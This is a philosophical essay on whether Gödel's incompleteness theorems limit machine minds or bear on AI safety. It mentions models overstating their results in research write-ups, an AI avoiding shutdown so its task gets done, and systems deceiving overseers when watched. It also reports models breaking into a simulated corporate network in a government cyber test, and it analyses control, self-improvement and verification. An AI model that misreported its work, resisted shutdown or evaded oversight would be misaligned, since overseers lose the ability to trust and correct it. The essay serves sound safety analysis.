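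Programs of this kind look many moves ahead and then score the resulting positions, mostly by the strength of the remaining pieces. Black's extra pieces produce a high score however far ahead the program looks, because nothing significant changes as the game goes on. The game is drawn only when a position has occurred three times or when each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. A person reasons about the wall itself and does not need to look ahead. Penrose is right that this is a better way to think about the position, and that Deep Thought had nothing like it.

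Later engines still have some of this weakness. Stockfish, which plays far better than any human, needs a long time to recognize the draw in positions like these. With too little time, it may evaluate the position as winning, give up a bishop to avoid a draw, and then lose. Other programs have done better. In *Diversifying AI* (2023), Tom Zahavy and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a team of versions of the program AlphaZero to play in different styles. The team solved twice as many difficult puzzles as AlphaZero alone, including Penrose positions. Programmers could also add a routine that checks whether any piece can get past a wall of pawns, but they have had little reason to, because such positions are rare in real games.

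Chess cannot support the claim about what is possible in principle, because there are finitely many chess positions and a program with enough time could work out the correct result of every one. The positions are evidence about the methods of particular programs, but the mathematical results of 2026 are more informative about those methods.

Penrose also uses an example about tiling. No program can decide, for every set of shapes made of squares, whether copies of those shapes can cover the plane without gaps. Penrose presents a set of three such shapes that can do so only in patterns that never repeat exactly. Working this out takes ingenuity, but these shapes follow a regular scheme that a program could search for. The theorem rules out only a program that gives the right answer for every set, and nobody has suggested that Penrose can do that.

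### Why a language model is not a list of theorems

The first step of Lucas's argument equates the sentences a machine can produce as true with the theorems of a formal system. This fits a program that prints theorems, but not a language model like Claude. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, or part of a word, in a text. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. As in McDermott's example, the program follows exact rules, but those rules do not guarantee that its sentences are true or consistent. The same model may assert a statement in one conversation and deny it in another.

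If we treated everything a language model might assert as axioms, the system would almost certainly be inconsistent, so Gödel's theorem would place no limit on it. Yet language models at least sometimes show the two behaviors that Lucas took as evidence of human consistency. They do not assert every sentence, and they often correct a mistake when someone points it out. Since inconsistent machines can behave this way, the behavior is much weaker evidence of consistency than Lucas thought.

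Within four days of the release of OpenAI's October results, Leech and colleagues counted three withdrawn proofs and 14 that had needed repairs, which they describe as normal in frontier mathematics. Published human work contains errors too. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups takes up tens of thousands of pages. When the startup Axiom Math used AI to translate the classification into formal code, it found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

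Gödel's theorem does apply when a model uses a proof assistant. Everything that Lean accepts, without extra axioms, is a theorem of one formal system. If that system is consistent, Lean will never accept a proof of its Gödel sentence, however good the model that writes the proofs. But the model can do what Lucas does and write in English that Lean's logic is surely consistent and that the Gödel sentence is therefore true. It can also propose adding the sentence as an axiom. Putnam's question about Lucas, whether he has good grounds for believing that the system is consistent, applies to the model too.

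### Computers have checked Gödel's proofs

Proof assistants have also checked proofs of the incompleteness theorems, which are supposed to set people apart from machines. Natarajan Shankar used a theorem prover to check a proof of the first theorem in 1986, and Russell O'Connor published another version in 2005, using the proof assistant Coq. In 2013 Lawrence Paulson used the proof assistant Isabelle to check a proof of both theorems. These researchers planned each proof, and the software verified the details, including the tedious coding of formulas as numbers or sets.

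AI systems now need much less help with work of this kind. In 2026 Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, "working largely autonomously", according to Anthropic. The mathematical ideas were not new, since Andrew Wiles published the original proof in 1995. But people had spent years developing methods for translating the proof into a form a computer could check, and Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had led a community effort to complete the translation since 2024.

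The machine-checked versions of Gödel's theorems support Putnam's objection to Lucas, because computers have now verified the part of the argument that takes mathematical skill. The remaining part is the belief that S is consistent, and people and machines are in similar positions on that. Two of the checkers that examined the Riemann proof come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities note that these guarantees are "relative to set theory", so they depend on assumptions about sets. Mathematicians who trust the result also trust those assumptions, as they did before AI.

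### Is success without understanding enough?

A defender of Penrose can accept all these results and reply that the machines do not understand what they prove. The mathematician David Bessis (2026) opens *The fall of the theorem economy*, subtitled "How AI could destroy mathematics and barely touch it", with Bill Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. On that view, 17 million lines of code that nobody can read are only a partial success. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in the October papers could do many new things with them, and sees this as a reason to keep human understanding central.

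This is a good reason to want readable proofs, but it concerns what people understand. According to Quanta Magazine, mathematicians also accepted and used the classification of finite simple groups for years, although no human had fully understood it. If a proof that no single person understands can be a human achievement, an unreadable proof is poor evidence that the machine that produced it had no insight.

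Another version of the reply is that the machines only appear to reason. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) mentions that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has used Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, as a warning about this. Hans tapped out correct answers with its hoof in Berlin in the early 1900s. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that it failed when the questioner did not know the answer, because it had been reacting to small, unintended movements. Mitchell's warning is useful for ordinary tests, where a model may have seen the answers during training, but it has less force for open problems, because nobody knew the answers. Alpöge's guidance could have supplied some of the insight in the Riemann proof, but a single prompt that states an unsolved problem reveals very little about the solution.

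One sign that someone understands an idea is that they can use it where nobody had thought to apply it. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) includes an example from the mathematician Roman Sauer, who had a favorite trick of replacing a geometric space with an object from a different field, ergodic theory. OpenAI's model used the trick, along with two papers based on it, to solve two problems that Sauer says "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions "deeply creative". A human came up with the trick, but Sauer also says that mathematicians mostly rely on a few tricks of their own. A stricter test would be for an AI system to write an explanation of the Riemann proof that experts could follow and use to prove new results. Nobody has produced such an explanation yet.

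A defender who accepts tests of this kind is making a claim about what computers can do, and the results of 2026 already count heavily against the stronger versions of that claim. Someone could instead hold, much as the philosopher John Searle did, that no performance would count, because understanding is an inner state that a computer lacks whatever it produces. That may be true, but it implies nothing about which theorems computers will fail to prove. Penrose cannot take this position, because in *Shadows* he rejects Searle's view and says that no computer could even properly simulate the outward effects of understanding. If he is right, the lack of understanding should eventually show in what computers do. He did not say when, so no single success refutes him, but each success in work that seemed to require understanding makes his view less likely.

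AI systems still do badly at some tasks. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) describes a test in which two models tried to invent a method for training AI systems as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their scores are weak evidence about the ability to invent one.

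This supports a modest form of the claim about insight. The models were poor at a kind of research where experiments are expensive and no proof assistant can check the results. But this was a single task, and the comparison was with a method that people had already found to work, which leaves out the human attempts that failed. The test also does not support the incompleteness argument, because inventing a better training method does not involve Gödel sentences or require knowing that any formal system is consistent.

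## Would a limit on machine minds make advanced AI safe?

Even if Lucas and Penrose are right that no Turing machine can do everything an idealized mathematician can do, a skeptic still has to explain why this limit would rule out an AI catastrophe. The skeptic could argue that machines with this limit must be less capable overall than people, or that machines lack consciousness or understanding and nothing without these can be dangerous. Some skeptics also argue that the theorems stop machines from improving themselves far beyond human level.

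### Better in one respect

Lucas claimed only that minds differ from machines, not that people are more capable in general. In 1961 he wrote that a machine may do better than a human mind "in nearly all respects", and admitted that the question on which it fails is "niggling", even "trivial". Failing that one question would show that a machine differs from a mind, but not which of them is more capable overall.

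Suppose a program is better than every human at breaking into computers and persuading people, and the arithmetic it asserts forms a consistent system, so that Gödel's theorem applies. Then there is a sentence G that the program can never assert, though we have granted that a person can see that G is true. But the program does not need G to find a flaw in a bank's software or persuade an employee to reveal a password. If a task required someone to vouch for G, the program could persuade a mathematician to do it.

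Defenders could not use this gap to keep an intruding program out either. Suppose the bank admits only visitors who supply a proof of G. The bank's computer has to check the proof, so it needs the rules of some stronger system in which G is provable. The intruding program can search through that system's proofs too and submit the one it finds without itself asserting G.

Lucas also wrote that "the mind always has the last word", but the mind has advantages in his game that people may lack in other contests with machines. The mechanist gives Lucas a full specification of the machine, the machine doesn't change, and Lucas can take as long as he likes to find its Gödel sentence. Someone whose network is under attack has none of these advantages. Even Stockfish, a fixed program of the kind Lucas called "dead", beats every human chess player.

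If Penrose is right that computers lack the understanding that everyday mathematics requires, they should fall short at much more than Gödel sentences. AI's results in 2026 count against this, but even if it were true, a machine less capable than people overall could still do great harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a catastrophe, points out that a system with fairly limited abilities can have major consequences if it is widely used or has a critical job. Superhuman ability also does not by itself make a system dangerous, so ranking minds and machines by overall ability is a poor guide to risk.

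### Can something without understanding have a plan?

Lucas and Penrose both connect the Gödelian ability with consciousness. Lucas argued that a conscious being can reflect on its own performance and remain the same being, whereas a machine that takes its own performance into account becomes a different machine, the old one with a part added. Penrose holds that understanding requires awareness and that no computation produces awareness. If they are right, today's AI is not conscious. The best argument that this would make AI safe is roughly the following.

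1. An AI system that escapes human control has to pursue some goal against our resistance.
2. To pursue a goal is to represent a situation that does not exist yet, and to choose actions because they lead to it.
3. A representation has to mean something to the system that has it, but the symbols in a computer mean something only to the people who interpret them.
4. So a computer has no goals or plans of its own, and cannot escape control in the way people fear.

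*The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, defends something close to step 3. It argues that a physical process is a computation only after someone with experiences has divided the continuous physics into a finite set of meaningful states, and that a computer can therefore simulate consciousness but cannot have it. But it does not go on to step 4. It describes artificial general intelligence as "a powerful, but inherently non-sentient tool", and recommends that safety researchers study the risks of treating this tool as a person instead of worrying about its welfare.

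The argument uses the word "goal" in two different senses. Step 3 is plausible only if having a goal requires understanding it, but step 1 is plausible only if "goal" means something much weaker. A system is hard to control if it keeps selecting actions that lead to a certain outcome and selects different ones when people get in the way. A guided missile does this in a small way, and nobody thinks it understands what a target is. Reserving the word "goal" for beings that understand would not make such systems easier to control. Some dangerous things lack goals even in the weaker sense. A virus does not represent or plan anything, yet it can cause a pandemic that kills millions.

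Researchers who study AI risk usually define their terms without reference to consciousness. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, capability is demonstrated ability on specified tasks, and agency is the way a deployed system selects and carries out actions in pursuit of a task. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) applies the same approach to deception. A system with no consciousness could deceive its overseers if it could tell when they were watching and adapt its behavior. According to *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk* (2025), people who think the danger depends on consciousness are confusing it with intelligence. The paper argues that intelligence directly predicts how much of a threat a system could be, while consciousness matters only in a few incidental scenarios. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) measures intelligence entirely by behavior. He argues that systems with superintelligent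 outputs would transform the world "whether or not" they were truly conscious or intelligent.

A skeptic may agree with Penrose and object that a system without understanding would not behave competently. Researchers can test that prediction. If the skeptic instead agrees with Searle that no behavior would show understanding, then a lack of understanding would not make AI safe.

### A test on a simulated company

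On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which reports that two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network without human help. The network, Zero Energy, imitates that of a fictional firm doing sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. Unlike AISI's earlier test networks, Zero Energy did not contain a weak path for models to find.

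The models started on a computer with a connection to the network but no login details for the company's systems. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, AISI gave them only the objective of recovering the scrambled form in which the research division stores its administrator's password. The models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier tests.

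GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run for GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. In April, the best result had been a first success by Claude Mythos Preview on a small, weakly defended network.

AISI's task was easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, and although automated protection was running, no person or AI system was responding to intrusions. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.

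These are good reasons not to conclude that the models could break into any company. They matter less for the argument about understanding. That argument implies that a system without understanding cannot carry out a long plan whose later steps depend on what the earlier ones uncover, but the models carried out such a plan in every run they completed. Either the models have some understanding, or this kind of plan does not require it.

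People chose the goal, so the result is no evidence that a model would decide on its own to attack a company. But a criminal can supply a goal as easily as AISI did, and Zorz notes that a human steering the model might have improved the results. A harmless goal also doesn't guarantee harmless methods. AISI specified what the models should obtain but not how, and they found routes that nobody had put there.

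Lucas wrote in 1961 that a machine would begin to have a mind of its own once it was no longer "entirely predictable and entirely docile". He meant that a machine is predictable if someone with enough time could calculate what it will do. A machine without a mind could be predictable in this sense and still be unsafe. These models run on ordinary computers, so they are predictable in this sense, yet their success surprised the people testing them. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

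### Would an AI that knew it was not conscious be safer?

A lack of consciousness could still make AI less dangerous by removing some motives. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) argues that developers should build AI that is provably not conscious and has good reason to believe that it is not. Such a system could question whether its own shutdown matters. It would also have no reason to regard itself as a "utility monster", a being whose welfare counts for so much that it outweighs everyone else's. An AI system that did, and that accepted utilitarian ethics, might conclude that killing all humans was morally right. The paper notes that this would be a success of alignment, since the system would be acting on the ethics it had learned.

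This is a better argument than the one about goals, but it depends on what the system believes. An unconscious system that had learned from human writing to describe itself as conscious might act on the same self-interested reasons as a conscious one. Even a system with no concern for itself has a reason to avoid shutdown, because its task won't get done if it is off. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* accepts that alignment problems would remain and that people could still use unconscious AI in extremely dangerous ways.

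### Improvement without proof

Many accounts of catastrophe involve AI that designs better AI. I. J. Good, one of Lucas's critics, described the idea in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design even better machines, which could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Chalmers divides the argument into three premises.

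- There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
- If there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any human.
- If there is AI of that kind, there will soon be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

Each premise holds only if there are no "defeaters", Chalmers's term for things like a disaster or a decision not to go ahead. The third also depends on a "proportionality thesis", the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

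One can try to use the second incompleteness theorem to argue against an intelligence explosion. Let S be the formal system that a machine reasons with, and S′ the system its proposed successor would use.

1. A careful machine adopts a successor only if it can prove that S′ is consistent.
2. If the successor is an improvement, S′ proves everything that S proves, and more.
3. Any contradiction in S would then be a contradiction in S′ too. S can prove this, so if S proves Cons(S′), it also proves Cons(S).
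4. By the second theorem, a consistent S does not prove Cons(S). So the machine never adopts an improved successor.

The last two steps are correct, and they describe a real difficulty for anyone who wants a self-improving machine with guarantees. A related result, Löb's theorem, sharpens that difficulty. But a machine can improve itself without step 1. Mathematicians adopted ZFC without a proof that it is consistent. AI companies train new models and measure how well they perform. Chalmers points out that evolution produced human intelligence with no forethought.

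Step 2 is also wrong about most improvements. Suppose a program that searches for proofs in ZFC rewrites itself to find them a million times faster. It can prove the same theorems as before and has the same Gödel sentence, but it is far more useful. A machine could also improve its memory or its choice of experiments without changing its axioms.

Even a machine that requires a proof before changing its code can improve itself in such ways. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a design he called a Gödel machine, which rewrites its own code whenever it finds a proof that the change would be beneficial. Because of incompleteness, it may miss some beneficial changes that it cannot prove are beneficial, but it can still make those it can prove are. Chalmers mentions Gödel machines as a theoretical example of self-improvement, and notes that in 2010 nobody had built one and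 the practical obstacles were large.

Chalmers also shows that the argument for an intelligence explosion needs only some capacity that amplifies itself, not a general notion of intelligence. Systems with more of such a capacity are proportionately better at creating systems that have it. Programming might be one example. Other capacities, such as doing science or making weapons, would then grow too if they are correlated with it. A machine's inability to assert its own Gödel sentence would stop this process only if programming skill depended on asserting such sentences, and human programmers work without thinking about their own Gödel sentences.

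### How high is the ceiling?

The theorems limit the arithmetic that a machine with fixed axioms can prove, but a limit offers protection only if it is near human level. Chalmers grants that physics and the principles of computation may limit intelligence. But he sees little reason to think humans are close to that limit, and says it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach it.

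The limit set by incompleteness is also very high, since even a program confined to ZFC can reach all of ordinary mathematics. Only an idealized mathematician supposedly exceeds that limit, and no real person comes close to that ideal.

Chalmers considers diminishing returns a more serious obstacle. If one generation of AI is 10% more intelligent than the last, the next might gain only 5%, and the one after that 2.5%. If the gains kept halving, the total would level off at about 21% without an explosion. AI research may turn out this way, but Gödel's theorems don't imply that it will. Epoch AI found that two recent models could not invent a training method as good as a human one, which is a better reason to doubt that an explosion is close. Chalmers adds that even with diminishing returns, a modest gain in intelligence together with a large gain in speed would have some of the same effects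 as an explosion. He thought the most likely obstacles were motivational, since people might decide not to build such systems, or the systems might decide not to build successors.

### Devices that use the right physics

Lucas and Penrose do not rule out artificial minds that lack the Gödelian limit. Chalmers discusses their arguments as objections to his first premise, that there will be human-level AI. He supports this premise partly on the grounds that the brain appears to be a machine in a broad sense, a system of parts that obey laws, so we should eventually be able to reproduce what it does. He thinks Lucas and Penrose are mistaken about the mind, but replies that even if they are right, the idea of an intelligence explosion does not require an AI to be a computer. If the brain relies on quantum processes that no computer can simulate, as Penrose believes, engineers could in principle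 build devices that use the same processes. Lucas also accepted that people might one day construct a mind, although he would not have called it a machine.

To rule out artificial minds altogether, a skeptic would have to hold that something nonphysical influences what the brain does and that nobody can reproduce it. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism but sees little evidence for one this strong, though he does not consider the question entirely settled.

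His reply works against anyone who says AI can never match us. It is less effective against someone talking only about digital computers, because the devices Penrose's theory would allow depend on undiscovered physics. If Penrose is right, machines that match the mind in every respect are probably a long way off. That would be some comfort if those were the only dangerous machines, but only until physicists found the missing theory. A device that combined human understanding with electronic speed would not have the weakness the skeptic is counting on.

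### The missing premise

Safety follows from the limit if we also assume that every way AI could cause a catastrophe includes a task that no Turing machine can perform, and that no person or non-computational device will perform that task for the AI.

This premise is false if mechanism is true, because people can cause catastrophes and some machine could do whatever people can. If mechanism is false, the premise could be true, but we would still need a reason to believe it. The only task incompleteness arguments identify is recognizing that certain arithmetical sentences are true, and nobody has described a catastrophe that depends on that ability.

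Lucas's own view counts against the premise. He accepted that we can build a machine to "simulate any desired piece of mind-like behaviour", and denied only that one machine could simulate every piece. He compared this to the fact that for any number there is a greater one, but no number is greater than all the others. Attacking a power grid and designing a pathogen are each single pieces of behavior, so his view allows for a machine that could do either.

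## Do the same theorems show that advanced AI cannot be made safe?

Some people use limiting theorems to warn about AI. They argue that if no program can always work out what another program will do, nobody can guarantee that an advanced AI is safe. InternetUA's *Межа суперінтелекту* ("The limit of superintelligence", 2026), a short Ukrainian news article, presents the halting problem as proof that machines will never be all-powerful, and a related theorem as proof that no AI can fully check another AI's safety. In October 2026 another Ukrainian site published *Невозможность создания абсолютно безопасного ИИ доказана математически* ("The impossibility of creating absolutely safe AI has been proved mathematically"). The research it credits, in the *Transactions of the American Mathematical Society*, is a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953.

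### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem states that for any non-trivial property of what programs do, no single program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that property. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. The theorem covers properties like "never outputs an odd number", but not properties of the code itself, such as "has fewer than 100 lines".

Safety is such a property. Suppose a program counts as safe if it never sends a certain forbidden command, such as one that opens the floodgates of a dam. No program can decide in every case whether another program is safe in this sense. The proof is as follows.

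1. Suppose a checker V takes any program and always answers correctly, "safe" or "unsafe".
2. Choose any program p and any input n. Write a new program N that runs p on n in isolation, so that nothing p does has any outside effect. If that run ever ends, N sends the forbidden command.
3. If p halts on n, N is unsafe. If p runs forever, N never reaches the command, so it is safe.
4. V's answer about N therefore tells us whether p halts on n. V could settle every halting question in this way, and Turing's construction shows that no program can do that.

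V is impossible only because it must always answer and never be wrong. A checker that is allowed to answer "don't know" can avoid ever being wrong. It would be useless if it always gave that answer, but a good one can approve many safe programs, and programmers routinely use such tools. Rice's theorem implies that a reliable checker will fail to approve some safe programs, but not that it will ever approve an unsafe one.

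The October article uses the theorem to conclude that nobody can prove mathematically that an AI will always behave safely. That does not follow, because the theorem only rules out a method that works for every program. Some individual programs can be proved safe, such as one that only prints 0 and stops.

### Accurate, trusted and as good as a human

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) use similar tools to prove a more surprising result in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*. They define three properties of AI systems that either answer a given problem or abstain.

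- **Accuracy:** the system never gives a wrong answer, though it may abstain.
- **Trust:** a group of people trusts the system if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate. The assumption may rest on a proof or on tests, and it may be mistaken.
- **Human-level reasoning:** whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system can solve that problem too. If the system makes random choices, it must have some chance of solving it.

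They prove that no system has all three properties. The proof uses the problem of deciding whether a program is well-behaved, meaning that it halts on every input. Let A be any AI system that answers "well-behaved", "not well-behaved" or "don't know". In the simplest case, A always finishes and makes no random choices. The "Gödel program" for A runs A on the Gödel program's own code. The program then loops forever if A answers "well-behaved" and stops if A answers anything else.

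1. Suppose A answers "well-behaved". Then the Gödel program loops forever and the answer is wrong. So if A is accurate, it does not give this answer.
2. A therefore gives some other answer, and the Gödel program stops. So the program is well-behaved.
3. People who trust A assume that it is accurate. By steps 1 and 2, they can prove that the Gödel program is well-behaved.
4. A cannot give this answer, so people can solve a problem that A cannot.

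An accurate A cannot answer "not well-behaved" either, since that would be false, so it has to abstain.

A real system might run forever on some questions, leaving the Gödel program waiting for an answer. The full proof avoids this by giving the Gödel program two inputs, a program P and a supposed record of A's run on P. The Gödel program checks the record step by step. If the record is genuine and ends in "well-behaved", it runs P on this same pair of inputs and returns "Not" followed by P's output. Otherwise it returns 0. If A is accurate, P halts whenever A has approved it, so the Gödel program always halts. But if A ever approved the Gödel program itself, someone could run the Gödel program with itself as P and the record of that approval as the second input. It would then need its own output before it could produce any, so it would never halt, and A's approval would have been wrong.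 The same proof covers systems that make random choices, because every possible run leaves a record.

Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to other tasks. Deciding whether a program halts is a planning problem, because a computation is a series of steps from a starting state and halting can be treated as the goal. They also prove that for any number of steps T, there is a program with a short proof that it does not halt within T steps, but an accurate A has to abstain on it unless A itself runs for almost T steps. In a version about safety, the program runs A on its own code and does something harmful only if A answers "harmless". An accurate A never gives that answer, so the program is harmless but A cannot certify it.

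The result also holds if the system only has to be calibrated, which is a weaker standard than accuracy. Here, a system is calibrated if the probability that it answers "halts" is within 0.25 of the true probability that the program halts. The new Gödel program runs the system many times to estimate how often it answers "halts". If the rate is above one half, the program loops, and if it is below, the program stops. If the system usually answered "halts", it would be wrong because the program would almost never halt. If it answered "halts" only occasionally, it would still be badly calibrated because the program would almost always halt. So a calibrated system never answers "halts", even though the program halts with a probability of at least 99%.

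### Does the theorem favor people?

The proof is correct, but people outdo A only because they are allowed to assume that A is accurate. A second machine, B, with the axiom "A is accurate" can follow steps 1 and 2 and reach the same conclusion. B has its own Gödel program, which A could solve if it had the axiom "B is accurate". Each machine can do something the other cannot, without any human insight.

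The theorem also applies to people if a person takes A's place. Suppose a program e-mails a mathematician its own code and the question "Will this program halt?", then waits for a reply. It loops forever if she replies "yes" and halts if she gives any other reply. If she is accurate and always replies, she cannot say "yes", yet colleagues who trust her can prove that the program halts. She is therefore not a human-level reasoner by Panigrahy and Sharan's definition. McCullough made the same point about Penrose with the "no" light experiment.

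Another odd consequence of their definition is that A could become a human-level reasoner without changing. If everyone stopped trusting A, nobody could use this proof any more, and the Gödel program would no longer count against A. An ordinary measure of ability would not depend on what other people believe about the system.

Lucas's argument has the same structure, with the machine's consistency as the extra premise. Panigrahy and Sharan avoid Putnam's objection to Lucas by making the premise an explicit part of their theorem. They describe their goal as "distinct from that of Penrose and Lucas", and they do not claim that people can do something no AI system can. They also correctly note that training a new system A′ to solve A's Gödel program would not help, because A′ would have a Gödel program of its own. Lucas's argument moves from one machine to the next in the same way.

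The theorem means that an accurate safety checker will fail to approve some harmless programs. The programs in the proof run the checker on themselves and then do the opposite of what it predicts. Panigrahy and Sharan suggest that programs may in practice come to consult AI systems about themselves once those systems have general abilities. A developer who submits such a program for approval can remove the part that consults the checker.

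### A machine that cannot vouch for its equal

A different problem arises when an AI must decide whether to build a successor that reasons in the same way. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, so that one design repeats like a tile on a floor. They wanted to know whether an AI could rewrite itself many times and provably keep its goals. The most straightforward design ran into what they called the Löbian obstacle, after Martin Löb's 1955 theorem.

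Löb's theorem states that if a formal system S with enough arithmetic proves "if S proves A, then A is true", then S proves A. S therefore cannot prove that its proofs of A are reliable unless it can already prove A. Löb's theorem follows from the second incompleteness theorem.

1. Suppose S proves "if S proves A, then A".
2. Let S* be S with not-A as an extra axiom. Then S* proves that S does not prove A.
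3. If S does not prove A, adding not-A to S cannot produce a contradiction. S* can follow this reasoning, so it proves its own consistency.
4. By the second theorem, S* is inconsistent. So S together with not-A leads to a contradiction, which means that S proves A.

Suppose an agent acts only when S proves that the action is safe, and it is considering whether to build a successor that uses the same system and follows the same rule. It cannot check each of the successor's future actions in advance, because a successor is most useful when it works out things its builder has not. The agent therefore needs a general argument that the successor will perform an action only if S proves that the action is safe, and that the action will therefore be safe. The second step requires S to prove "if S proves that the action is safe, then it is safe". By Löb's theorem, S can prove this only for actions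 that it can already prove safe, so the agent cannot approve the successor.

The agent could approve a successor that uses a weaker system whose soundness S can prove. That successor would need an even weaker system for its own successor, so an AI that kept improving itself in this way would have to rely on less mathematics with every generation.

This is a difficulty for anyone who hoped to prove that an AI and its descendants would stay safe. But an agent that relies on tests, as AI companies do, can build a successor without such a proof, and the successor may still be safe.

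Researchers have proposed several ways around the obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the second agent think but not act, as an assistant that proves theorems for the first. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. The paper adds that the problem becomes much harder if the second agent is allowed to act. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) describes agents that have strong evidence for their particular beliefs but no general belief that whatever they believe is true. Löb's theorem cannot be derived in their logic.

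Another approach is to stop requiring proof. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers procedures that estimate quantities from arguments that fall short of proof, and that revise the estimates when given better arguments. Löb's theorem does not seem to apply to them, so such a procedure could plausibly trust itself. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that the theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning.

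*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on Armstrong's observation. Its agents choose whatever has the highest expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by probability. In the simplest result, an agent chooses a plan for every situation at once, and its outcomes are assumed to depend on how it behaves, not on how it thinks. A plan that includes rewriting itself can then never be better than one that produces the same behavior without rewriting, so the agent has no reason to change itself. Demski and colleagues do not find this result very satisfying, because an agent that decides everything at once never has to trust a later version of itself.

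An agent that decides one step at a time does have to trust its later self, and it can choose badly if it doesn't. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It wins $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing for one of each. If it expects its other self to press red, it will press red too and miss the $10. Demski and colleagues first rule out such cases by assumption, and they admit that the agent then trusts itself because of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good. They describe their results as sketches, still far from giving practical advice. They have found a way around Löb's theorem but don't yet have a method for building an AI that stays safe.

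### Is alignment unverifiable?

In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used the theory of undecidable problems to argue that nobody could guarantee that a superintelligence would stay contained. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues more broadly that no algorithm can certify that a fixed general AI is safe in a way that is infallible, complete and fast enough to use, and that none can certify in advance that an AI will remain safe as it modifies itself. He concludes that only narrow AI can be certified safe forever.

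The first argument starts from Rice's theorem, so it is about a checker for all programs. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that one can check a single fixed, finite system by searching through everything it might do, but says the search may be hopelessly long. Chess has about 10⁴⁴ positions, and a general AI would have far more possible states. This is a serious problem for exhaustive searches, but a proof does not have to search exhaustively. Lagrange proved that every whole number is a sum of four squares without checking each one.

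Gumbau Mezquita also replies to a 2025 proposal by G. A. Melo and colleagues, who want developers to build only AI systems that are guaranteed to halt. He points out that no algorithm can certify a safety property across all possible finite systems, which follows from a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. But a developer needs a guarantee only for the system it is about to release, so the reply is relevant only if that system might later turn itself into any other finite system.

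The second argument, by Gumbau Mezquita, deals with that possibility. He considers a fixed rule that turns each program into its next version. He assumes that the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe, that a program which never gives any output is unsafe and stays unsafe, and that what the new version does depends only on what the old one does. He proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the rule preserves its status as safe or unsafe. The theorem is correct. He infers from it that no algorithm can tell whether a program known to be safe will still be safe after the next change, and that lasting certification is possible only for systems that have stopped changing what they do.

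Neither conclusion follows. In the paper's example of such a rule, "safe" means that a program halts on every input, and the rule makes every program run forever on all inputs except 0. If we know that a program is safe, we know that its next version will be unsafe, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is right about every program known to be safe. The undecidability comes only from programs that we don't know to be safe or unsafe now.

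A similar rule refutes the claim about lasting certification. The definition of safety stays the same, and the rule depends on the program's answer to input 0. If that answer is an even number, the next version adds 2 to every answer. Otherwise, the next version never answers anything. This rule meets the conditions of the theorem, since it turns a program that always answers 1 into one that never answers. But if the first program always answers 0, the next version always answers 2, the one after that 4, and so on. The system never stops changing, yet it is easy to prove that every version halts on every input.

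Gumbau Mezquita also argues that using one AI to supervise another cannot help, because an adequate supervisor would have to be a general AI and would need its own supervisor. But a supervisor can require the AI to prove that its action is safe and then check only the proof. This takes much less ability than finding the proof, because a small program can confirm that each step follows the rules. He objects that the AI could not carry out safe actions whose proofs were too complex, but that would make the AI less useful, not less safe.

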